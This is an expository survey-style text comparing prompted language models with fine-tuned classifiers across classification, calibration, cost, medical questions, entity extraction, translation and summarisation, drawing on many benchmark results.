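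Averaged over the 15 collections, Llama 3.1 8B with three examples scored 0.495. This was slightly above a fine-tuned DeBERTa (0.474) and about the same as naive Bayes (0.499), but below SciDeBERTa, a version pretrained on scientific text (0.531), and a tuned random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (0.556). GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.335. Its interface returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, and Proboszcz and Cichosz counted the rest as zero, which may have lowered its score.

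The prompted models nearly tied with the classifiers only when they were given labelled examples. For each article, Proboszcz and Cichosz retrieved the three most similar labelled abstracts from the data used to train the classifiers. The four open models averaged 0.476 with those examples and 0.363 without any. Proboszcz and Cichosz also chose the prompt, readout and retrieval method that did best on average over these same 15 collections, so the few-shot scores are probably a little high.

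### When a label's name is enough

These results fit the explanation given earlier for the crossing points. Prompting does best where a label's name already defines the class, and training does better where the boundary is a convention chosen by the annotators or the dataset's designers. Such conventions can be arbitrary. In GoEmotions, raters used 27 emotions, which the dataset's own mapping groups into six. The mapping puts curiosity and confusion under "surprise", which few people would guess from the word, but training examples show the grouping directly.

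If the labelling convention is the obstacle, different prompted models should get stuck at about the same score, because none of them can infer the convention from the label names. The scores in Rafe and Das's benchmark support this. On GoEmotions, nine prompted models, from about 2 billion weights to Gemma's 31 billion, all scored between 57 and 62 per cent, while DeBERTa reached 75.6. On Banking77, six models whose developers don't list it as training data scored between 82 and 84, against 95.0. Similarly, on AG News, Jev, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all scored close to 88, and the encoders scored near 94.

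Weak models can also fail to use the information in label names. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, had a large model write a definition for each label and a rule for each pair of labels that people might confuse. For example, a rule might assign papers about algorithms to computer science and papers about circuits to electrical engineering. For each text, their program finds the most likely labels and the most relevant rules, and a small model then chooses among the labels. With Qwen3.5-4B, this gave the best result of the methods they compared on all four datasets, including CLINC150 and Banking77.

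The large model wrote those rules from the label names and a task description, without seeing any labelled examples. The rules can therefore help a small model interpret the names, but they can't include a bank's own conventions. A bank could add those to the prompt. If its annotators wrote guidelines, these are probably the easiest substitute for training data to obtain.

Labels can also correct a prompted model without any training. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question for each of eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. With the usual cut-off of 0.5 for "yes", it scored an F1 of 0.50, counting all the answers together. With a cut-off for each clause type chosen on 1,000 labelled examples, F1 rose to 0.75. Jev had ranked the clauses well but answered "yes" too often, which the new cut-offs corrected. On clauses in German consumer contracts, tuning the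 cut-off left F1 at 0.20. Deciding whether a clause is void under German law takes knowledge that neither the wording of the question nor a cut-off supplies.

### How far the confidence can be trusted

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well their confidence predicts their errors. This matters when a program acts on confident answers and sends the others to a person. The usual measure is calibration error. Rafe and Das sorted each model's answers by confidence, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and computed

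calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N the total, c_b the group's average confidence and a_b the share of its answers that were right. Suppose the film site has two groups of 100 reviews. In the first, average confidence is 95 per cent and 90 answers are right. In the second, confidence is 70 per cent and 60 are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 7.5 points.

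The next table gives the error in points. Gemma appears twice because its two readouts give the same answer in nearly every case but with very different confidence.

| Dataset | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Jev | Gemma, probabilities written in its reply | Gemma, probabilities of the option codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Banking77 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| GoEmotions | 11.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 41.6 |

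On CLINC150, Gemma matched DeBERTa's accuracy, and its written probabilities were about as reliable. On the other two datasets, the prompted models were less accurate and overconfident. Deußer and colleagues found the same connection between accuracy and calibration across 22 datasets on which Jev chose from a list of options. Jev's calibration error tended to be larger where its accuracy was lower, and it was overconfident on 20 of the 22.

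Dividing the scores by a temperature, as described earlier, corrects much of this. On the four social-science tasks together (politeness, personal attacks, power, and the hashtag-labelled emotion posts from the section on contamination), it cut Jev's calibration error from 25.1 points to 3.8. The combined figure understates the error, because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. Measured task by task, between 4.8 and 8.4 points remained. A fitted temperature may also not suit a different set of options. The decision model Kev-9B has a built-in temperature that raised its calibration error on CLINC150 from 5.1 points to 37.7, apparently because the developer had fitted it on questions with far fewer options.

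### Answering only the confident cases

A more practical measure is coverage, the share of items a system can answer by itself while keeping its error rate below a limit. On workflow decisions, Jev and Qwen3.6-27B, read through its option codes, had nearly the same accuracy, at 73.2 and 73.3 per cent. With a 5 per cent error limit, however, Jev could answer 13 per cent of the items and Qwen 42 per cent. A company would therefore have to check 87 per cent of decisions by hand with Jev and 58 per cent with Qwen.

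On CLINC150, at the same error rate, DeBERTa could answer all the items, Gemma 97 per cent of them using its written probabilities, and Jev 93 per cent. DeBERTa needed no threshold because its error rate on all items was already 4.7 per cent. On politeness, personal attacks and power, no model could answer more than 17 per cent of items.

These figures come from thresholds chosen on the test items themselves, so a working system would do somewhat worse. When Rafe and Das chose Jev's threshold on separate workflow data, its error rate came to 5.8 per cent. They also tried a stricter procedure, called Learn-then-Test, that gives a guarantee. It works like this:

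1. Fix 50 possible thresholds before looking at any data.
2. For each threshold, take the labelled items the model would answer and count the errors.
3. Test whether so few errors could plausibly arise if the true error rate were above 5 per cent.
4. Keep the lowest threshold that passes, after a correction for having run 50 tests.

For 90 per cent confidence across all 50 tests, each test may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.1 / 50 = 0.002. A model whose true error rate is 5 per cent gets n answers in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.002 only when n reaches 122. A threshold therefore needs at least 122 answers to pass if all are correct, and more if any are wrong. With this guarantee, Jev could answer 52.8 per cent of CLINC150 messages and Gemma, with written probabilities, could answer 50.7 per cent. Most of the other models could answer none. Gemma could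 also answer none with option-code probabilities, because it put at least 99.9 per cent on its first choice for 96 per cent of the messages, so no threshold could separate good answers from bad.

A model's confidence scores can partly make up for its lower accuracy. In Deußer and colleagues' tests on Banking77, Jev classified 79.7 per cent of all messages correctly, but 96.3 per cent of the half where it was most confident. In Rafe and Das's sample of the same dataset, DeBERTa classified 95.0 per cent of all messages correctly. A bank without labelled messages could use Jev for about half of its messages with the accuracy of a trained classifier, but would need people for the rest.

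Gemma and Jev match the fine-tuned DeBERTa in accuracy on valid requests, but they are worse at detecting requests that fit none of the options. Rafe and Das added 200 requests to CLINC150 that belong to none of its 150 intents. DeBERTa was more confident about a random valid request than about a random invalid one 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for Gemma and 92.1 per cent for Jev. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent error rate on valid requests, Jev accepted 31 per cent of the invalid ones and Gemma 33 per cent. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option lowered these figures to 19.5 and 17 per cent.

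### Speed and cost per item

The CLINC150 results also show the cost of avoiding labels. Rafe and Das timed DeBERTa at 58 milliseconds per message but did not calculate its cost. At the $0.48 an hour they assumed for its graphics card, a million messages would cost about $8 if the card were always busy, or about $31 if it were busy a quarter of the time. The times for the two generative models are averages over a batch, so a single request would take longer.

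| System on CLINC150 | Accuracy | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 58 ms | about $8 |
| Jev | 91.3% | 148 ms, including the network | $110 |
| Gemma 4 31B, written reply | 94.2% | 885 ms | $289 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, option codes | 91.2% | 3,609 ms | $1,181 |

A prompted model has to process all 150 options with every message. At its listed price, Jev's charge works out to about 2,600 tokens per message, though the messages are short. On Deußer and colleagues' nine ordinary text classification datasets, most with only a few labels, Jev cost about $23 per million requests.

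Valdes Gonzalez's encoders ran on two rented CPU cores, without a GPU, and cost $5 to $33 per million requests. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o cost $192 per million on SST-2 and $843 on IMDB, and Claude cost $327 and $1,175. Adding examples raised those costs by about 80 to 100 per cent and improved the IMDB score by less than a tenth of a point. Jev's prices suggest that the large cost gap is specific to general chat models. A typed decision model that reads a short list of options can cost about as much as an encoder.

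The speed results are less one-sided than Valdes Gonzalez's summary, in which the encoders' latency is one to two orders of magnitude lower. On IMDB, GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, faster than BERT at 480 and RoBERTa at 622. On SST-2's short texts, BERT took 147 milliseconds, GPT-4o 377 and Claude 1,394. The slowest responses differed more. On AG News, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 5.7 seconds for Claude with examples in the prompt and more than 0.6 seconds for BERT.

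Valdes Gonzalez also ranks the models by a single score, F1 / cost × exp(−latency / τ), where τ sets how much latency matters. DistilBERT comes first on every dataset. This is almost inevitable, because halving the cost doubles the score, while the models' F1 values differ by a few per cent. A classifier with half the F1 at a quarter of the cost would score twice as high at the same latency. A film site that loses customers over wrong labels would also need to include the cost of those errors.

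Combining the approaches can cut costs. Rafe and Das used this-that-model-1.0, a small decision model already trained on CLINC150 data, to answer the messages it was confident about and passed the other 30 per cent to Gemma. Together, the two models matched Gemma's 94.2 per cent at 37 per cent of its cost. The saving nearly disappeared when the first model had not been trained on the task, as with Kev-9B, which passed on 74 per cent of the messages. A company with enough labels to train the first model could also fine-tune DeBERTa, which scored 95.3 per cent by itself.

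These prices exclude the cost of labels. Suppose the film site pays ten cents for each of its 1,200 labelled reviews, or $120. At the SST-2 prices, BERT costs about $185 less per million reviews than GPT-4o, so the site would recover the labelling cost after roughly 650,000 reviews. BERT costs about $16 less per million than Jev, which costs $23, so the site would need to classify more than seven million reviews to recover the same cost.

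## Question answering, translation, extraction and summarisation

Besides classifying texts, people use language models to answer questions from memory, pick out the names in a document, and translate or summarise text. Prompting first looked competitive on such tasks in 2020, when Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned systems on more than two dozen datasets. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so its scores show what pretraining and a prompt could do by themselves.

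### GPT-3 in 2020

GPT-3 did best on closed-book question answering, where a model answers factual questions without looking anything up. The main comparison was with T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on each dataset's questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
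| T5, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5, with extra pretraining for questions | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 without any examples. Its few-shot score also beat the 68.0 of a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On the other two datasets, it needed examples to come close. Brown and colleagues suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

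GPT-3 is 16 times the size of T5, and its scores rose smoothly with model size, which Brown and colleagues link to larger models absorbing more knowledge. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so the comparison reflects how many facts each model had stored more than the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests, with 32 examples in the prompt. That was slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-large and 17 points below the best fine-tuned system.

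| SuperGLUE, selected tests | Best fine-tuned system | BERT-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 89.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Everyday cause and effect (COPA) | 94.8 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 93.8 | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 92.5 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 49.4 |

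GPT-3's weak results were on tests that compare two pieces of text. On WiC, it did no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt several times didn't help. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs with three possible labels, all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33 per cent, which is chance.

Six of the eight tests also used far more than 32 labels each, because Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 examples from the training data for every test question.

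In translation, few-shot GPT-3 compared better with supervised systems when translating into English than from English. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. From German into English, GPT-3 scored 40.6 and the best supervised system 40.2, though Brown and colleagues doubted that this supervised score was the best possible. From English into German, GPT-3 scored 29.7 and the best supervised system 41.2. From English into Romanian, the scores were 21.0 and 38.5. English made up 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training data.

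### What has changed since 2020

Later prompted models have closed much of the gap on sentence comparison and translation. Jev's high zero-shot score on English sentence pairs, given in the previous section, was on the same kind of task that GPT-3 failed, though with a different dataset. In translation, a prompted model came first in most language pairs of a 2025 contest, described below.

SuperGLUE is no longer a good measure of the progress because some developers, including those of T0++, have trained on it. Instruction tuning also explains part of the progress. FLAN's training data included translation, summarisation and closed-book questions, and later developers have widely used such tasks. A prompted model has therefore often trained on the task already, but usually not on a particular dataset's labels.

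### Medical questions

Medicine is a good test of whether a general model needs specialist training. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave several models multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and from published cases. They included no examples in the prompt and took every answer from the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Exam, five options | Exam, four options | Cases from a medical journal (NEJM) | Case reports (DiagnosisArena) |
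|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, general | 39.7 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 36.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, medical | 47.7 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, general | 39.4 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, general | 68.6 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 54.4 |
| MedJev, 9B, medical | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 55.5 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Specialist training raised the score of MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, by 6 to 20 points. But Qwen3.5-9B, a general model about twice its size, beat it by 12 to 21 points. A general model that has absorbed more of the medical literature can evidently beat a smaller specialist. MedGemma might have done better if it could have written out its reasoning first, since answering with a single letter doesn't let a small model work through a case.

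Lee and colleagues built MedJev, a typed decision model, by taking an open version of Qwen3.5-9B already trained for decisions and adapting it on hospital notes. MedJev beat Qwen3.5-9B by about four points on both versions of the exam, but its smaller leads on the published cases could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues credit the decision training, though the hospital notes could explain the gain equally well. In earlier work, GPT-4 scored 74.7 and 78.9 per cent on the two versions, just above MedJev.

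The exam questions have been public since 2020, so any of these models may have been trained on them. Lee and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the 10,178 questions in the exam's training set. Such training would probably help less than it does in classification, because the model must already know the medicine, and the answer to a question about kidney disease is little help with one about heart failure.

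### Predictions about patients

The same models did less well when the answer depended on a particular hospital. Lee and colleagues also gave them patients' records from one US medical centre and asked, for example, whether the patient would die in hospital. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on up to 1,000 labelled records. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing.

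| Outcome | MedJev | Qwen3.5-9B | XGBoost, trained | Labels a trained model needed to match MedJev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 | More than 1,000 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 | About 1,000 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 | About 200, with a word-count classifier |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 | About 200 |
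| Admission, predicted two hours later | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 | About 100 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mostly on how ill the patient is, which a model can judge from general medical knowledge. Admission also depends on the hospital's policies and free beds, which a model can learn about only from local records. As with labelling conventions in text classification, one or two hundred local examples were enough for a trained model to outperform the prompted one.

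The mortality result is weaker than it looks. Only about 2 per cent of admissions end in death, so a random sample of 1,000 training records contains about 22 deaths, although Lee and colleagues had more than 265,000 training admissions available. MedJev's lead over XGBoost could also be due to chance. The notes used to adapt MedJev came from the same medical centre as the test records, so if they covered the test patients, MedJev could have learned how those stays ended. However, Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.899 without the notes, so most of the performance doesn't depend on them.

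MedJev's probabilities were far too high. It gave patients an average risk of death of 31.2 per cent, when 2.6 per cent died. Lee and colleagues corrected this with a formula that has two fitted numbers, a and b:

p′ = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a is positive, the formula changes the patients' predicted probabilities but not their order of risk. Fitting it on 50 labelled records cut the calibration error from 28.6 points to about 3.

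### Extracting names and terms

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, place or drug. The hard part is often deciding where a name starts and ends. Suppose annotators mark "Anna Weber", "Charité", "Berlin" and "3 May" in the sentence "Dr Anna Weber joined Charité in Berlin on 3 May", and a model that hasn't been given their rules returns "Dr Anna Weber", "Charité", "Berlin" and "May". Under exact matching, the model gets two of the four names right and returns two wrong ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A relaxed score that accepts overlapping names gives 1.0.

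*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) shows how much training on such rules can change the ranking. Without examples, all nine large language models in its main comparison did worse than two fine-tuned BERT models, which had relaxed F1 scores of 0.836 and 0.841. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models, one of them by 4.8 to 7.9 points. A fine-tuned language model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.833, about level with BERT. The large models were evidently capable of the task but had lacked the dataset's labels.

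A few examples in the prompt can improve extraction. In *IntLawNER* (2026), which covers texts on international law, five examples improved every prompted model. The gain in F1 ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 14.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from near the bottom of the ranking to second place. According to the paper, the examples showed the models where to end each name. A fine-tuned Legal-BERT reached an F1 of 0.820 over all names together, but its scores on single types ranged from 0.078 to 0.932.

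Examples are less useful when a model misunderstands an entity type itself. *NER-D* (2026), a German benchmark on which models averaged an F1 of only 0.43 to 0.51 without examples, reports that a few examples often teach annotation conventions, but that a precise understanding of the types is harder to acquire. It also reports that fine-tuning can use information from hundreds of examples.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025), few-shot prompting beat a trained encoder on one type of entity and did much worse on another. For names of rare diseases, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.702 without examples, 0.776 with them and 0.837 after fine-tuning, while BioClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical text, scored 0.704. For another of the four entity types, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.230 without examples and 0.223 with them, far below both BioClinicalBERT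 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. The prompted scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best across all the prompts and ways of choosing examples.

*Token and Span Classification for Entity Recognition in French Historical Encyclopedias* (2025) gave OpenAI models a single labelled example. On some labels, including geographic coordinates, which look much the same everywhere, they beat a fine-tuned model built with spaCy, a standard language-processing toolkit. The OpenAI models did far worse on rarer and less consistent labels.

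### Translation

The main public test of translation systems is the contest at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, most of them built by fine-tuning a language model. The organisers added the other 24, mainly general language models, which they prompted with an instruction and no examples. People marked the errors in the best systems' translations for 16 language pairs, and for 14 of those pairs they also scored each passage from 0 to 100.

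Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or joint first among machine systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the professional human translation in most of those. The next table compares the best general model with the best submission fine-tuned for translation. Different people judged each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| From English into | Best prompted general model | Best fine-tuned submission | Human translation |
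|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 (Claude 4) | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Czech | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The amount of text available in each language probably explains much of this pattern. In Chinese, Ukrainian and Czech, which have plenty, a fine-tuned model with 7 or 14 billion weights kept up with much larger general models, and both beat the human translation. In Estonian and Icelandic, which have far less, the large models did much better than the fine-tuned one, probably because they had been trained on more of the available text, but human translators beat them. Bhojpuri, an Indian language that the organisers class as low-resource,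 is an exception, with Gemini scoring 94.9 and the human translation 92.6.

The organisers call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and several systems wrote Swahili instead. But the professional translation scored only 9.6, and the four Maasai judges agreed with one another less than the judges for any other language did, so the scores may reflect problems with the judging as well as with the translations.

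The table mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of model size. A cleaner comparison is between GemTrans, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the original model with only a prompt. People judged both in five language pairs. GemTrans scored 5.8 points higher on English to Estonian, and between 2.4 points lower and 1.6 points higher on the other four. These results may understate the value of fine-tuning, because people judged the original model only where automatic scores had ranked it fairly high. On English to Italian, fine-tuning raised the score of the smaller Gemma 3 12B from 53.6 to 71.8.

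The University of Amsterdam team that fine-tuned that smaller Gemma changed its approach for the 2026 contest. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves translations at inference time. The system prompts a language model for a translation, then repeatedly for improved versions. It then prompts language models to compare the candidates in pairs and outputs the one with the most wins.

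Companies often have past translations that a model can use as examples. A study presented at the Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) compared language models prompted with similar past translations against ModernMT, a dedicated translation system adapted to the subject area. Similar examples consistently worked better than random ones, with the largest gains for low-resource languages. ModernMT was better overall, but Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages.

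### When people and automatic scores disagree

In the 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, ranked first under automatic scoring in all but one language pair, though human judges usually preferred Gemini. Kocmi and colleagues think this may be because Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained using reinforcement learning with automatic translation scores as the reward, and the contest's automatic ranking used scores of the same kind.

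In the extreme case, Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first on the automatic scores but got 3.2 out of 100 from human raters. Command A, a general model from Cohere, got 74.0 from the raters when the organisers simply prompted it. A version that Cohere had tuned for the contest got only 34.6, yet it ranked well above the original on the automatic scores, which would have led anyone relying on them to conclude that fine-tuning helped. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that automatic scores detect poorly.

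For this reason, *North Small Translate*, Cohere's report on its 2026 translation model, replaces two standard learned scores with judgements by GPT-5.6 Sol. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also uses a language model as judge, and places GPT-5.5, a general model, near the top of the 2026 entries along with Lumen, a model trained for translation. Neither result shows what people would prefer, because a language model may favour text that resembles its own.

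### Summarisation

Summaries are especially hard to score automatically, because two good summaries of one article can share few words. The traditional metric, ROUGE, measures the overlap with a human-written summary. In its simplest form, it is an F1 score based on the single words the two summaries share.

Suppose the reference is "The council approved a new bridge on Monday" and outputs are scored by word overlap. "The council approved a new park on Monday" scores 0.875 because it shares seven of the eight words, although it gets the main fact wrong. The correct paraphrase "City leaders voted to build another river crossing" scores 0 because it shares none.

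Fine-tuning teaches a model the length, phrasing and choice of facts in the reference summaries, so it raises word overlap with them, which ROUGE measures, whether or not readers prefer the result. A prompted model hasn't seen those references and writes in its own style. In 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett found that readers strongly preferred the news summaries GPT-3 wrote from an instruction alone to those of models fine-tuned on large summarisation datasets, although GPT-3 scored lower on overlap. A few examples in the prompt can show the model the style of the references, which may raise its ROUGE score without making the summaries more accurate.

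References can be a poor standard even when the metric works as intended. In the 2025 translation contest, the professional human translation was in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. A system that translated better than the reference could lose points for every difference from it. *REBEAL* (2026) introduced seven kinds of errors into the references and ranked nine translation systems again. Most kinds hardly changed the ranking, but "entity swap" errors reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of letters.
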